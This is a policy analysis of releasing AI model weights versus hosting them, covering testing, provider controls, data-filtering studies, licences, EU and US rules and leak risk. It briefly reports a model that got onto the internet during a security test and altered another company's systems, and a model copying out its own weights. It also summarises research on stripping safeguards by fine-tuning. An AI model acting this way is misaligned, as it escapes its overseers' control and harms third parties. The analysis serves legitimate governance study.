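Testing the weights alone can also mislead. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that faults often arise from how a model interacts with the filters, databases and instructions around it. In its invented example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies this as a crisis, and a language model writes a suitable reply. The employee ends up with a formal report on file. Each part may have done roughly what it was supposed to, and testing the language model alone would not have revealed the problem.

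This is a strong reason to test the finished product, whoever holds the weights. If the provider hosts the model, its filters may stop a dangerous answer that the bare model would give, so a test on the weights would overstate the risk to that product's users. If the recruitment firm runs the weights itself, the provider's filters are gone, so testing should start with the bare model and then move to the complete tool, with the firm's own instructions and filters. Testing through the API would have covered the provider's part of the system automatically, but without showing how it worked.

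### What a small firm is likely to do

The right to run a test is of little use to a firm that can't carry it out. Few recruitment firms employ anyone who could train a classifier on a model's internal calculations, and many lack the hardware to run a large model. Bucknall and Trager spoke to a researcher who had ruled out fine-tuning the largest open models because of the cost and complexity.

There is much better evidence on what firms could test than on what they do test. Bucknall and Trager interviewed researchers rather than product developers, and the audits of hosts measured the endpoints but didn't cover what customers do. The closest evidence on everyday practice comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found 92 projects with public code that used language-model APIs among papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024. Twenty-one of those projects used at least one shadow API,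 a service with no documented link to the real model. The researchers needed to know which model had produced their results, and had more technical skill than most small businesses. If so many of them used shadow APIs, a recruitment firm may not look closely at its supplier either.

For such a firm, the cheap tests probably matter most. It can send matched CVs through the API, keep the answers, and repeat the test every month or after any announced update. If it rents an open-weight model, it can also pay someone for an afternoon to compare the host's answers with those from the published weights. Finding out why two matched applicants received different scores would require the weights and someone who knows how to use them, but the firm doesn't need that explanation before it stops using the tool to reject people.

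## What the provider can still see and stop after sharing the weights

A firm that holds a model's weights can test the model more thoroughly than one that uses a hosted версию, but the provider then learns less about how the firm uses it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary where anyone can download the weights. At that point, the provider loses the controls that come with hosting. Restricted sharing is harder to classify because the recipient runs the model but has signed a contract.

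| Control | API | Restricted sharing | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing queries | Provider can log them | Only if the recipient reports them or allows inspection | None, unless the provider also hosts the model |
| Filtering | Provider runs the filters | Contract can require filters; recipient can remove them unless the copy is locked | Anyone can remove them |
| Correcting faults | One fix reaches every user | Provider sends a fix, and the contract can require the recipient to install it | Provider publishes a fix; holders decide whether to use it |
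| Enforcing terms | Close the account or sue | Sue a known recipient, or refuse it later models | Find the user first, then sue under the licence |
| Tracing copies | No copies outside, barring theft | List of recipients; fingerprints | Download counts and published versions; private copies stay hidden |
| Withdrawing the model | Switch it off | Demand deletion, which is hard to verify | Remove the download; existing copies still work |

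Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can monitor requests much as a closed provider does. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, recommends that hosts do so. They wrote it for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, after a workshop in April 2024. They add that monitoring may be infeasible when people run a model on their own machines, and that it is unclear how many prefer to use a hosting company. Hosts have no automatic duty to tell the provider what they see.

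Correcting a fault is difficult even when everyone is honest. Suppose the provider discovers that its model marks down applicants who mention a career break. It can publish a corrected version, but a recruitment firm may already have fine-tuned the old one on its clients' hiring records. The firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests to use the correction, so it might put off the update for months. Under restricted sharing, the contract could set a deadline. After a public release, the provider can only recommend the new version, and it can't repair other people's modified versions, which may also contain the fault.

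The provider's ability to withdraw the model is limited in the same way. Srikumar and colleagues point out that the provider can't effectively decommission systems that others have built with the weights.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

A provider that shares the weights loses these controls, so it has to rely more on what it does before release. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards trained into a model. The protection from filtering the training data might last longer, because a model that never learned about a dangerous subject has no hidden knowledge to recover, and an attacker would have to teach it the subject.

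O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They asked the models questions about dual-use biology as a fairly harmless substitute for questions about biological weapons. Their strongest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final stage and removed about 5% of that stage's documents. For comparison, they trained a model of the same design on unfiltered data.

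The filtered models scored at chance level on one form of the biology test, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid the safeguards added after training but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. This may be the most practical result for downstream developers. A recruitment firm that fine-tunes a model on harmless CVs could accidentally weaken its trained safeguards, but would be unlikely to teach the model virology.

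The filtered models could still use information they received later, and they answered questions about a relevant paper well when the researchers put its abstract in the prompt. Adding another safeguard after training helped, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool may add little if the user could have run the same search. That is reasonable for simple facts, but less so for a long task in which the model has to combine many papers.

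Filtering the training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies. In the studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. They suspect this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but not to be abusive. If they are right, a provider probably couldn't filter out a bias against older applicants. Cybersecurity knowledge is also difficult to filter, because much of what a model needs to defend a system also helps it attack one. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

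### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI was much more doubtful about filtering. Before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's own training methods to fine-tune the model for biology and for cybersecurity, and compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level.

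In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and scored lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with web browsing.

The cybersecurity training made little difference. After training on 264 practice challenges, the altered model still scored below o3 on professional-level challenges. Neither model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

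OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and this finding contributed to its decision to release the model. The company was judging its own product, but it had seriously tried to produce an unfavourable result. It did not fine-tune the rival open models as it had gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The researchers also warned that a series of releases could gradually raise the capabilities of open models to a dangerous level, even if each release added only a little.

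The test was reassuring about one model in 2025, but it provides little evidence about stronger ones. GLM-5.3, for example, has since completed several multi-stage attack scenarios in Irregular's tests.

### Why the two studies disagree about filtering

OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To test whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After they trained o4-mini to stop refusing, the two models did about equally well on biology, and the researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

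The most obvious difference is that O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document their blocklist caught, including many harmless ones, whereas OpenAI kept about half of the biology data in question. A model can still learn a fact from the half that remains, especially if several documents repeat it.

The two studies also made different comparisons. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same design with and without the filter, so they could attribute the knowledge gap to the filter with some confidence. OpenAI compared two separate products, and other differences between them could have hidden an effect. O'Brien and colleagues also used small models with no chatbot training and tested them mainly on factual questions. OpenAI tested a strong reasoning model on tasks such as finding errors in laboratory protocols, where general skill may make up for some missing facts.

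The studies are therefore compatible, since a thorough filter can keep a small model from learning a subject even though a light one may do little to a powerful model. Neither study shows how a thorough filter would affect a leading model of 2026. Casper and colleagues also think the details of the filter matter, but developers rarely publish enough about what they removed for anyone to compare filters properly.

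### What it costs to undo a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that fine-tuning the Deep Ignorance models for ten thousand steps would cost about $50 in computing. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

In experiments published in October 2026, researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. The filtering made them worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins, and the effect was larger in bigger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size, but was at most about $80 for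 the largest model.

O'Brien and colleagues had expected data to be the harder thing to get. They cite an estimate that the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity question sets their test came from, and the accompanying data, cost more than $200,000 to make. Genuinely dangerous material might take even more expertise to collect. They admit that nobody knows how good the data would have to be. Filtering could therefore stop an amateur who downloads a model and uses it unchanged, but only slightly delay a laboratory that has the missing data.

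In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi reported a way to make the missing knowledge harder to teach, using medicine as a harmless example. They filtered out the documents with the most medical content and trained the model normally on the rest, but every 50 steps they used some of the removed documents to push it away from predicting medical text.

At about one billion weights, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical papers. A model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million, about a twentieth as much. This advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model tested. The obstacle is still small in absolute terms, because the billion-weight model was trained on about 20 billion tokens (20 per weight) and an attacker would need only about 0.01% of that amount. The method also made the model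 somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to preserve.

Tse and colleagues still rank filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models, and recommend combining it with others. A provider can also avoid relying on filtering alone by making two versions of a model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests this for closed models, with a filtered version for the general public and a fully capable one for trusted users. A provider could adapt this by publishing the filtered weights and hosting the full version. Maiwald and colleagues mention a technique that could make the two versions cheaper to produce. It confines the dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights during training, and the provider can then delete those weights from one version and keep them in the other.

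Few providers describe doing anything of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded model family from each of ten organisations in 2025. Six organisations mentioned selecting training data for safety to some extent, though not always at the stage that matters most for resistance to tampering. Only gpt-oss came with tests of what an attacker could do by altering the weights, and none mentioned training models to resist such changes. Some developers may have done more than they wrote down.

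### Llama's licence and contracts with known recipients

A licence can forbid harmful uses even when the provider has no technical way to prevent them. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's Llama models, which the licence forbade, as an example of how hard such terms are to enforce.

To act on the allegation, Meta would have had to show that the system was based on Llama, identify who was responsible and find a court with jurisdiction over them. It had no logs from copies on other people's machines, and these steps are difficult when the defendant may belong to a foreign military.

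One alleged breach can't show how often people ignore licences, and a foreign military is about the hardest user to hold to one. A public licence is more useful against a bank or a cloud company, which has a known address, lawyers who read the terms and something to lose in court. Z.ai's security-review clause may work because it applies to a few very large companies whose services are easy to find.

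Srikumar and colleagues also point out that usually only the rights holder, or someone acting for it, can enforce a licence, and that enforcement costs money. They add that users can interpret the same terms differently, and that strict terms may drive users to models with looser ones, leaving the more careful provider with less influence over how people use AI.

If Meta had instead given the weights to one named laboratory under a contract, it would know whom to question, and the two could have agreed in advance on inspections and on a court to settle disputes. Meta could also threaten to withhold the next model, which may be more effective than threatening a lawsuit. That threat would not work under a public licence, because a laboratory that broke the licence could still download the next release.

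Even with the contract, Meta wouldn't see what the laboratory asked the model, and an inspection could miss a second copy. If the weights leaked, whoever obtained them wouldn't have signed the contract, so Meta would need another legal claim against them. A contract therefore works best with a recipient that has a reputation to protect and wants to keep doing business with the provider.

### Following public copies

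After a public release, a provider can at least see download figures, such as the roughly 94,000 that noze counted for GLM-5.3. These are a poor measure of use, because one company might download the same model each time it sets up a server, while another might download it once and serve a million customers.

Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub also show who has published modified versions of a model and when, according to an early overview of the open-model debate by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. These records can reveal a lot about what people want from a model. For example, Casper and colleagues report that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A site can remove such a model, make it harder to find or suspend the uploader's account. But Srikumar and colleagues observe that enforcement relies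 on user logins, so it affects registered uploaders more than people who only download.

The weights of a modified model may contain evidence of which model it came from, even if the uploader doesn't say. Casper and colleagues describe methods that compare weights to reconstruct a model's family tree, or to test whether two models were trained independently. If Meta could obtain the weights of a suspected military system, such a test might help show that the system was based on Llama.

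Comparing two models takes fairly little computing power, but mapping how all the models on a site such as Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons. The methods also have trouble with models that combine several parents, and with a new model trained on another's answers, because the two may have completely different structures. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can make it even harder to trace.

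Watermarks are no better for identifying users, because everyone who downloads the same file gets the same mark. Casper and colleagues add that fine-tuning the model or storing its weights less precisely can make current watermarks undetectable.

All these methods miss copies that people keep to themselves. A recruitment firm that downloads a model, fine-tunes it and runs it on its own server might appear in the public record as a single download.

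### How much oversight each arrangement keeps

The claim that a provider "keeps some oversight" is strongest for an API. The provider can look for misuse and stop it, but it can miss some and sees only part of what happens. For example, it may have every CV and score that the recruitment firm's software exchanged with the model but not know whom the employers rejected.

Under restricted sharing, the provider knows who received the weights and can hold them to an agreement. It can see how they use the model only through reporting or inspections, and a contract that allows inspections achieves little unless someone carries them out.

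Locking the copy gives the provider more control. The provider could also split the model, so that the recipient runs most of it but has to contact the provider's server for the rest. The provider could then cut off a recipient by refusing to run its part. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, and nobody knows how much of a large model the provider would have to hold back. Sending data back and forth for every token would also slow the model down.

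After a public release, the provider can see and stop very little. It can watch public websites, publish corrections and sometimes enforce its licence against a company it can identify. It can't see or stop a particular private use. Researchers can examine the weights and hosts can monitor their own customers, but the provider can't promise that they will.

A provider that plans to release a model's weights can get some of the benefits of hosting by hosting the model first, as Z.ai did briefly with GLM-5.3. Srikumar and colleagues suggest starting with restricted access and watching for new harms while the provider can still decide against releasing the weights.

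## Who has to test and answer for the model under the law

Suppose a recruitment tool marks down applicants who took a career break, and one of them complains. The company that trained the model is best placed to find out how the model learned to do this. The firm that built the tool knows that employers use the scores to reject people, which the company that trained the model may not know. Lawmakers have to decide which company should have tested for the fault, and whether the answer changes when the firm runs its own copy of the weights.

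A natural rule is that whoever can find and fix a problem should have a duty to do so. This works well for a hosted model, because only the provider can correct the weights or block a dangerous request on its servers, and only the firm can stop its tool from ranking applicants.

If a provider's duties ended when it lost control of a model, it could escape them by publishing the weights of a risky model. But the provider controls the decision to publish, so a better rule gives each duty to whoever can act on it at the time. Before release, the provider can test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and keep the weights private if the results are bad. After release, it can't monitor private copies, but it can still publish corrections. Downstream developers should answer for the changes they make to the model and for how they use it.

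In July 2026, EU lawmakers banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not designed for this purpose if they foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The explanatory recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggest that a provider with "effective control", for instance through a website, could monitor misuse and give people a way to report it. A provider's duties when someone gets around the safeguards depend partly on how it released the system, and the recitals mention open-source release. But every provider needs adequate safeguards before release, such as cleaning the training data. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

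### Rules for the provider, the downstream developer or neither

A firm with the weights controls the model but may not know what its own fine-tuning has damaged, and without that knowledge the control is of little use. The provider can't predict everything that thousands of firms will do with the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines what policymakers could do about this. The paper, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, covers only developers who modify a model, not those who use it unchanged.

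Governments could regulate these developers directly, for example by making them register, test the modified model and report incidents. A regulator could then act against a firm that had removed a model's safeguards, instead of relying on the provider to do so. But the rules would cover a very large and varied group of developers, many of whom might lack the access or information they need to find the risks.

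Governments could instead make providers guard against risky modifications. A provider might have to vet customers before letting them fine-tune, monitor what they train on, or include a safety margin in its risk assessment for changes that others are likely to make. This approach keeps the number of regulated companies small, but many of these measures are impractical once the weights are public. Providers might also forbid useful modifications or monitor their customers too closely.

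The remaining option is to pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and the ordinary law of negligence. Courts can deal with harms that no lawmaker foresaw, but only after somebody has suffered them. The injured person would also have to prove that a developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, usually with much less information than the developer has. The provider's contract may determine which company bears the cost, and a small recruitment firm is unlikely to have much influence over those terms.

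The main objection to direct regulation is that small firms can't meet the duties. Williams and her co-authors expect high compliance costs to drive some start-ups out of the market and to tempt others to ignore the rules, and they doubt that there are enough experts to produce good safety assessments for everyone. They also found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, though such cases are hard to trace.

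The objection is a good reason to keep the duties light, but not to remove them. A firm with five employees can screen a million applicants, and its small size does nothing to protect them. It can also do some of the most useful tests cheaply, such as sending matched CVs through the tool. It probably can't assess whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, and requiring every firm to do so would produce mostly paperwork.

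Williams and colleagues therefore recommend that governments start with voluntary guidance and, whenever they regulate providers, require them to consider modifications. They would add duties for downstream developers only if serious risks remained. Under the test they sketch, a downstream developer would be covered only if the original model was already regulated and the developer either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to think the modification created an unacceptable risk. Covered developers would have to register and show that the modified model was still safe enough.

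A recruitment firm that fine-tuned a model on harmless CVs would normally fall outside this test, even if the training accidentally weakened the model's refusals. That seems fair to the firm, but it leaves a gap, because a firm that never checks its model won't know if the refusals have weakened, and the test covers only firms that weaken them knowingly.

### Separate duties for the model and the product in the EU

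The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for products built on them. Under the Act, the company that trained the model is the model's "provider", and the recruitment firm is the "provider" of its tool. Employers that use the tool are "deployers".

The duties on model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market by the time the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The duties on high-risk products were due to start in August 2026, but the July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

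These model duties apply however the provider supplies the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count an API, a public download and a copy on a customer's own servers as ways of placing a model on the market. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video, with exceptions for models that are narrower or more versatile than their training computation suggests. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

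Providers must give downstream developers documents that explain what the model can and can't do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture, the format of its inputs and outputs, what a developer needs to integrate it, and where its training data came from. The provider must also keep a fuller file for the authorities, including the results of its own evaluations, which don't appear in the Commission's summary of what downstream developers receive. So a recruitment firm might learn what kind of data went into the model without learning how the model performed in the provider's bias tests. If the provider doesn't supply the required documents, the firm can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

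Nothing in these lists gives the firm access to the weights, token probabilities or a fixed version of the model. The law holds the firm responsible for its tool but mostly lets the provider decide what access the firm gets for testing.

### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare documentation for the authorities or for downstream developers. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need a representative in the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data, because people can learn little about either from the weights.

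The exemption is narrower than the everyday meaning of "open". The licence must let people obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The provider can't charge for the model, though it can sell optional services. Licences that limit use to research or require extra permission above a certain number of users don't qualify. A licence can include proportionate safety restrictions if they are based on objective criteria. The security-review clause in Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 could be hard to fit within that allowance, because it depends on a company's revenue and leaves the review to Z.ai's discretion.

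Providers that share a model under restrictions get no exemption, so a hospital that receives a copy of a general-purpose model under contract is entitled to the provider's documents. A hospital that downloads a qualifying open model has to rely on public information, but the difference may be small in practice because that information must describe the model's capabilities and limitations and explain how to integrate it.

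None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk that comes from the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU. The law presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a recall, but that couldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

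### When modifying a model makes a firm its provider

A downstream developer becomes the provider of a modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Very few firms will reach that threshold. The computing used in training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens the model learns from. If the original model learned from 15 trillion tokens, a firm retraining all its weights would need about five trillion tokens to reach the threshold, or five billion CVs of 1,000 tokens each. If the firm can't find out or estimate how much computing the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³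 for any other.

A firm that passes the threshold only has to document its own changes and the data it used, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the firm takes on the testing, reporting and security duties that go with it.

The threshold is easy to apply and protects small firms from duties they couldn't perform, but it is a poor measure of danger. Che and colleagues showed that a tiny amount of fine-tuning can bring back dangerous knowledge. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, while most of the improvements studied raised benchmark scores more than using five times as much computing power for training would have. The Commission could still decide that a smaller modification had made a significant change, because the one-third figure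 is only indicative. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the threshold today and describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking.

The guidelines also apply the rule that responsibility follows control to fine-tuning through an API, where it may be unclear whether the customer or the provider has modified the model. The Commission says in a footnote that who controls the weights may be an important factor, and with an API that is normally the provider.

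### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out ways for model providers to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to protect a model's weights against insiders and outside attackers until they publish the weights, with measures such as encryption and a record of every device that holds a copy.

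Signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release. They can skip this if the model is similar in safety to one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for evaluators in good time and found none. The second exception is understandable while there are few good evaluators, but it lets a company follow the Code and still release a model no outsider has tested.

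The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show by other means that it complies with the law, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The July 2026 amendments make clear that signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission also regards the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident that the provider of a model with systemic risk must report, including when the model itself copies them out.

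### The recruitment tool under each arrangement

Almost any tool that ranks applicants will count as high-risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's May draft guidelines, lists screening, shortlisting, grading and ranking among the covered uses. A tool that recommends or evaluates candidates is covered even if a recruiter makes the final decision. A tool that only checks job adverts for discriminatory wording would not be high-risk.

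| Question | Hosted model through an API | Modified copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the original model? | Its provider | Its provider |
| Who answers for the recruitment tool? | The firm | The firm |
| Who answers for the fine-tuned model as a general-purpose model? | Its provider, in all likelihood | Nobody in particular, unless the change is significant |
| What must the provider tell the firm? | The documents for downstream developers | The same documents, unless the open-source exemption applies |
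| Who decides when the model changes? | The provider | The firm |

From December 2027, the firm will have to manage the tool's risks, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation and make sure people can oversee the tool. These duties apply whether the firm uses an API or its own copy of the model. For recruitment tools, the firm carries out the formal assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the tool first. National authorities will supervise the tool, while the AI Office supervises the underlying model.

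A firm that uses a model through an API has to answer for its tool even though it can't open the model. If applicants with career breaks get lower scores, the firm can change the model's instructions, stop using the scores or switch to another model, but it can't repair the weights. The European Commission's *Article 25* page explains that a firm also becomes responsible for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one or turns an ordinary system into one by giving it a high-risk purpose. So if the provider of a general chatbot excludes recruitment from its permitted uses and a firm turns the chatbot into a recruitment tool anyway, the firm takes on the duties.

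With a modified copy, the firm can investigate the fault and retrain the model. It must test the resulting tool for bias. But because its fine-tuning will be far below the one-third threshold, it would have no clear duty under the model rules to check whether the training also made the model more likely to explain how to attack a computer network. The original provider's tests wouldn't show such a change. The change would matter little while the model stays inside a recruitment product, but more if the firm publishes the modified weights.

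Having a copy of the model may also make some bias tests easier to do lawfully. The July amendments let developers use sensitive data, such as health records, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. One condition is that no other party receives or gains access to the data. A strict reading would make it hard to test for bias against disabled applicants by sending real medical details to a provider's API. A firm with its own copy could run the test in-house.

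Applicants may wait a long time for any of this protection. If the firm starts selling its tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change. If the tool uses an API and the provider replaces the model, it isn't obvious whether that counts as a significant change. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modifications and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

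### Voluntary commitments and pending bills in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord covers only these six American companies, so it doesn't bind Z.ai or Moonshot, whose open-weight models American firms can download.

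*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, the last point at which a regulator can keep the weights from spreading. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

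Before the accord, the Trump administration started a voluntary safety review of advanced models that apparently left out open-weight ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a trade group, the Little Tech Association. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the campaign that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks they need the same review as closed ones. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should exempt the model from review.

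Opponents reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, but reviewers can test the model with its safeguards already removed, before anyone publishes the weights. This is a stronger answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training a new model on their answers. MacCarthy's answer understates the difference between open and closed models, since a host can refuse to fine-tune and can close accounts.

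A review has little effect unless the government can restrict a model that fails it, and critics doubt that anyone can ban a file already online. MacCarthy points out that most people would get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and both are subject to American law. A ban would probably keep the model out of ordinary businesses, but it would do much less to stop a criminal group with a saved copy and its own servers. MacCarthy accepts that facilities abroad are the real problem, and wants the United States to negotiate with China and to make safety review a condition of selling any model in the American market.

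Export controls have similar limits. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took effect because the company could switch off its hosted models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights, but only at the right chokepoints, which no longer include the publisher.

### China's draft export controls

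China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies and would restrict companies from deploying certain models abroad, though foreign customers could still use them through a website, an app or an API. The American order in June did nearly the reverse by restricting hosted access.

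Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The strictest rules would therefore seem to apply to restricted sharing, such as a Chinese provider installing a private model on a European bank's servers. Chinese companies could still offer the bank hosted access, and the bank could keep using any weights they had already published.

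## Why shared weights are more likely to leak

Sharing a model's weights makes a leak more likely because more organisations hold copies. If a Chinese provider installed a private model on a European bank's servers, a thief could copy the weights from either the provider or the bank, and some of the bank's own staff and contractors could probably copy them too. How much more likely a leak becomes depends on who the recipients are and how well they guard their copies.

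### How long it takes to copy a model

A model is a set of files, and files are easy to copy. In 2023 Meta's largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A one-gigabit line carries 125 megabytes a second, so it could copy the model in about 17 minutes. Mistral's trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, would take a little over two hours over the same line.

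Because the files are large, defenders can also slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave the server that holds the weights. RAND (2024), a report on securing model weights that drew on interviews with about 30 experts, suggests such a limit and gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about 285 years. A researcher could still run experiments on the server and take away the results, which are usually small.

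The real margin is narrower, because a thief might settle for a compressed copy or part of the model. RAND therefore advises defenders to set the limit as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. Some of its experts called such limits incredibly useful, while others thought they would fail to prevent theft and would seriously obstruct legitimate work.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that a limit on outgoing data works only if it covers every outgoing connection at every place that stores the weights. A provider that hosts its own model can at least attempt this. Under restricted sharing, the provider sends the complete files to each recipient. If one recipient keeps a copy on a machine with an ordinary internet connection, a thief can steal that copy and avoid the provider's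 limit.

### What each extra holder adds

Every recipient adds people and machines through which the weights could leak. A university group might give access to four researchers, the department's system administrator and a contractor who maintains the servers. Suppose one researcher copies the weights to a workstation for a weekend experiment, and the nightly backup then copies the workstation. There are now three copies and the provider knows about only one of them, although nobody has done anything malicious.

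Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue of risks includes leaks from a select group given access to the weights, such as institutional researchers. They say the risk can increase as more people get access, and that the source of a leak becomes harder to identify, though a separate fingerprint in each copy may help identify it. They don't estimate how large the risk is.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk of a leak could grow with the number of holders. Suppose each of *n* holders, including the provider, independently has the same chance *p* of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance that none of them leaks the weights that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the results are as follows.

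| Holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.3% |

These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured *p*, and real holders are neither equal nor independent.

When some holders protect the weights much less carefully than others, they can account for most of the risk of a leak. Suppose nine of ten holders each have a 0.1% chance of a leak and the tenth has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one leak is then 20.7%. Halving the risk at all nine careful holders would reduce this only to 20.4%, while halving it at the careless one would reduce it to 10.8%. A provider in this position should focus on improving the careless recipient's security, or refuse to share the weights with it.

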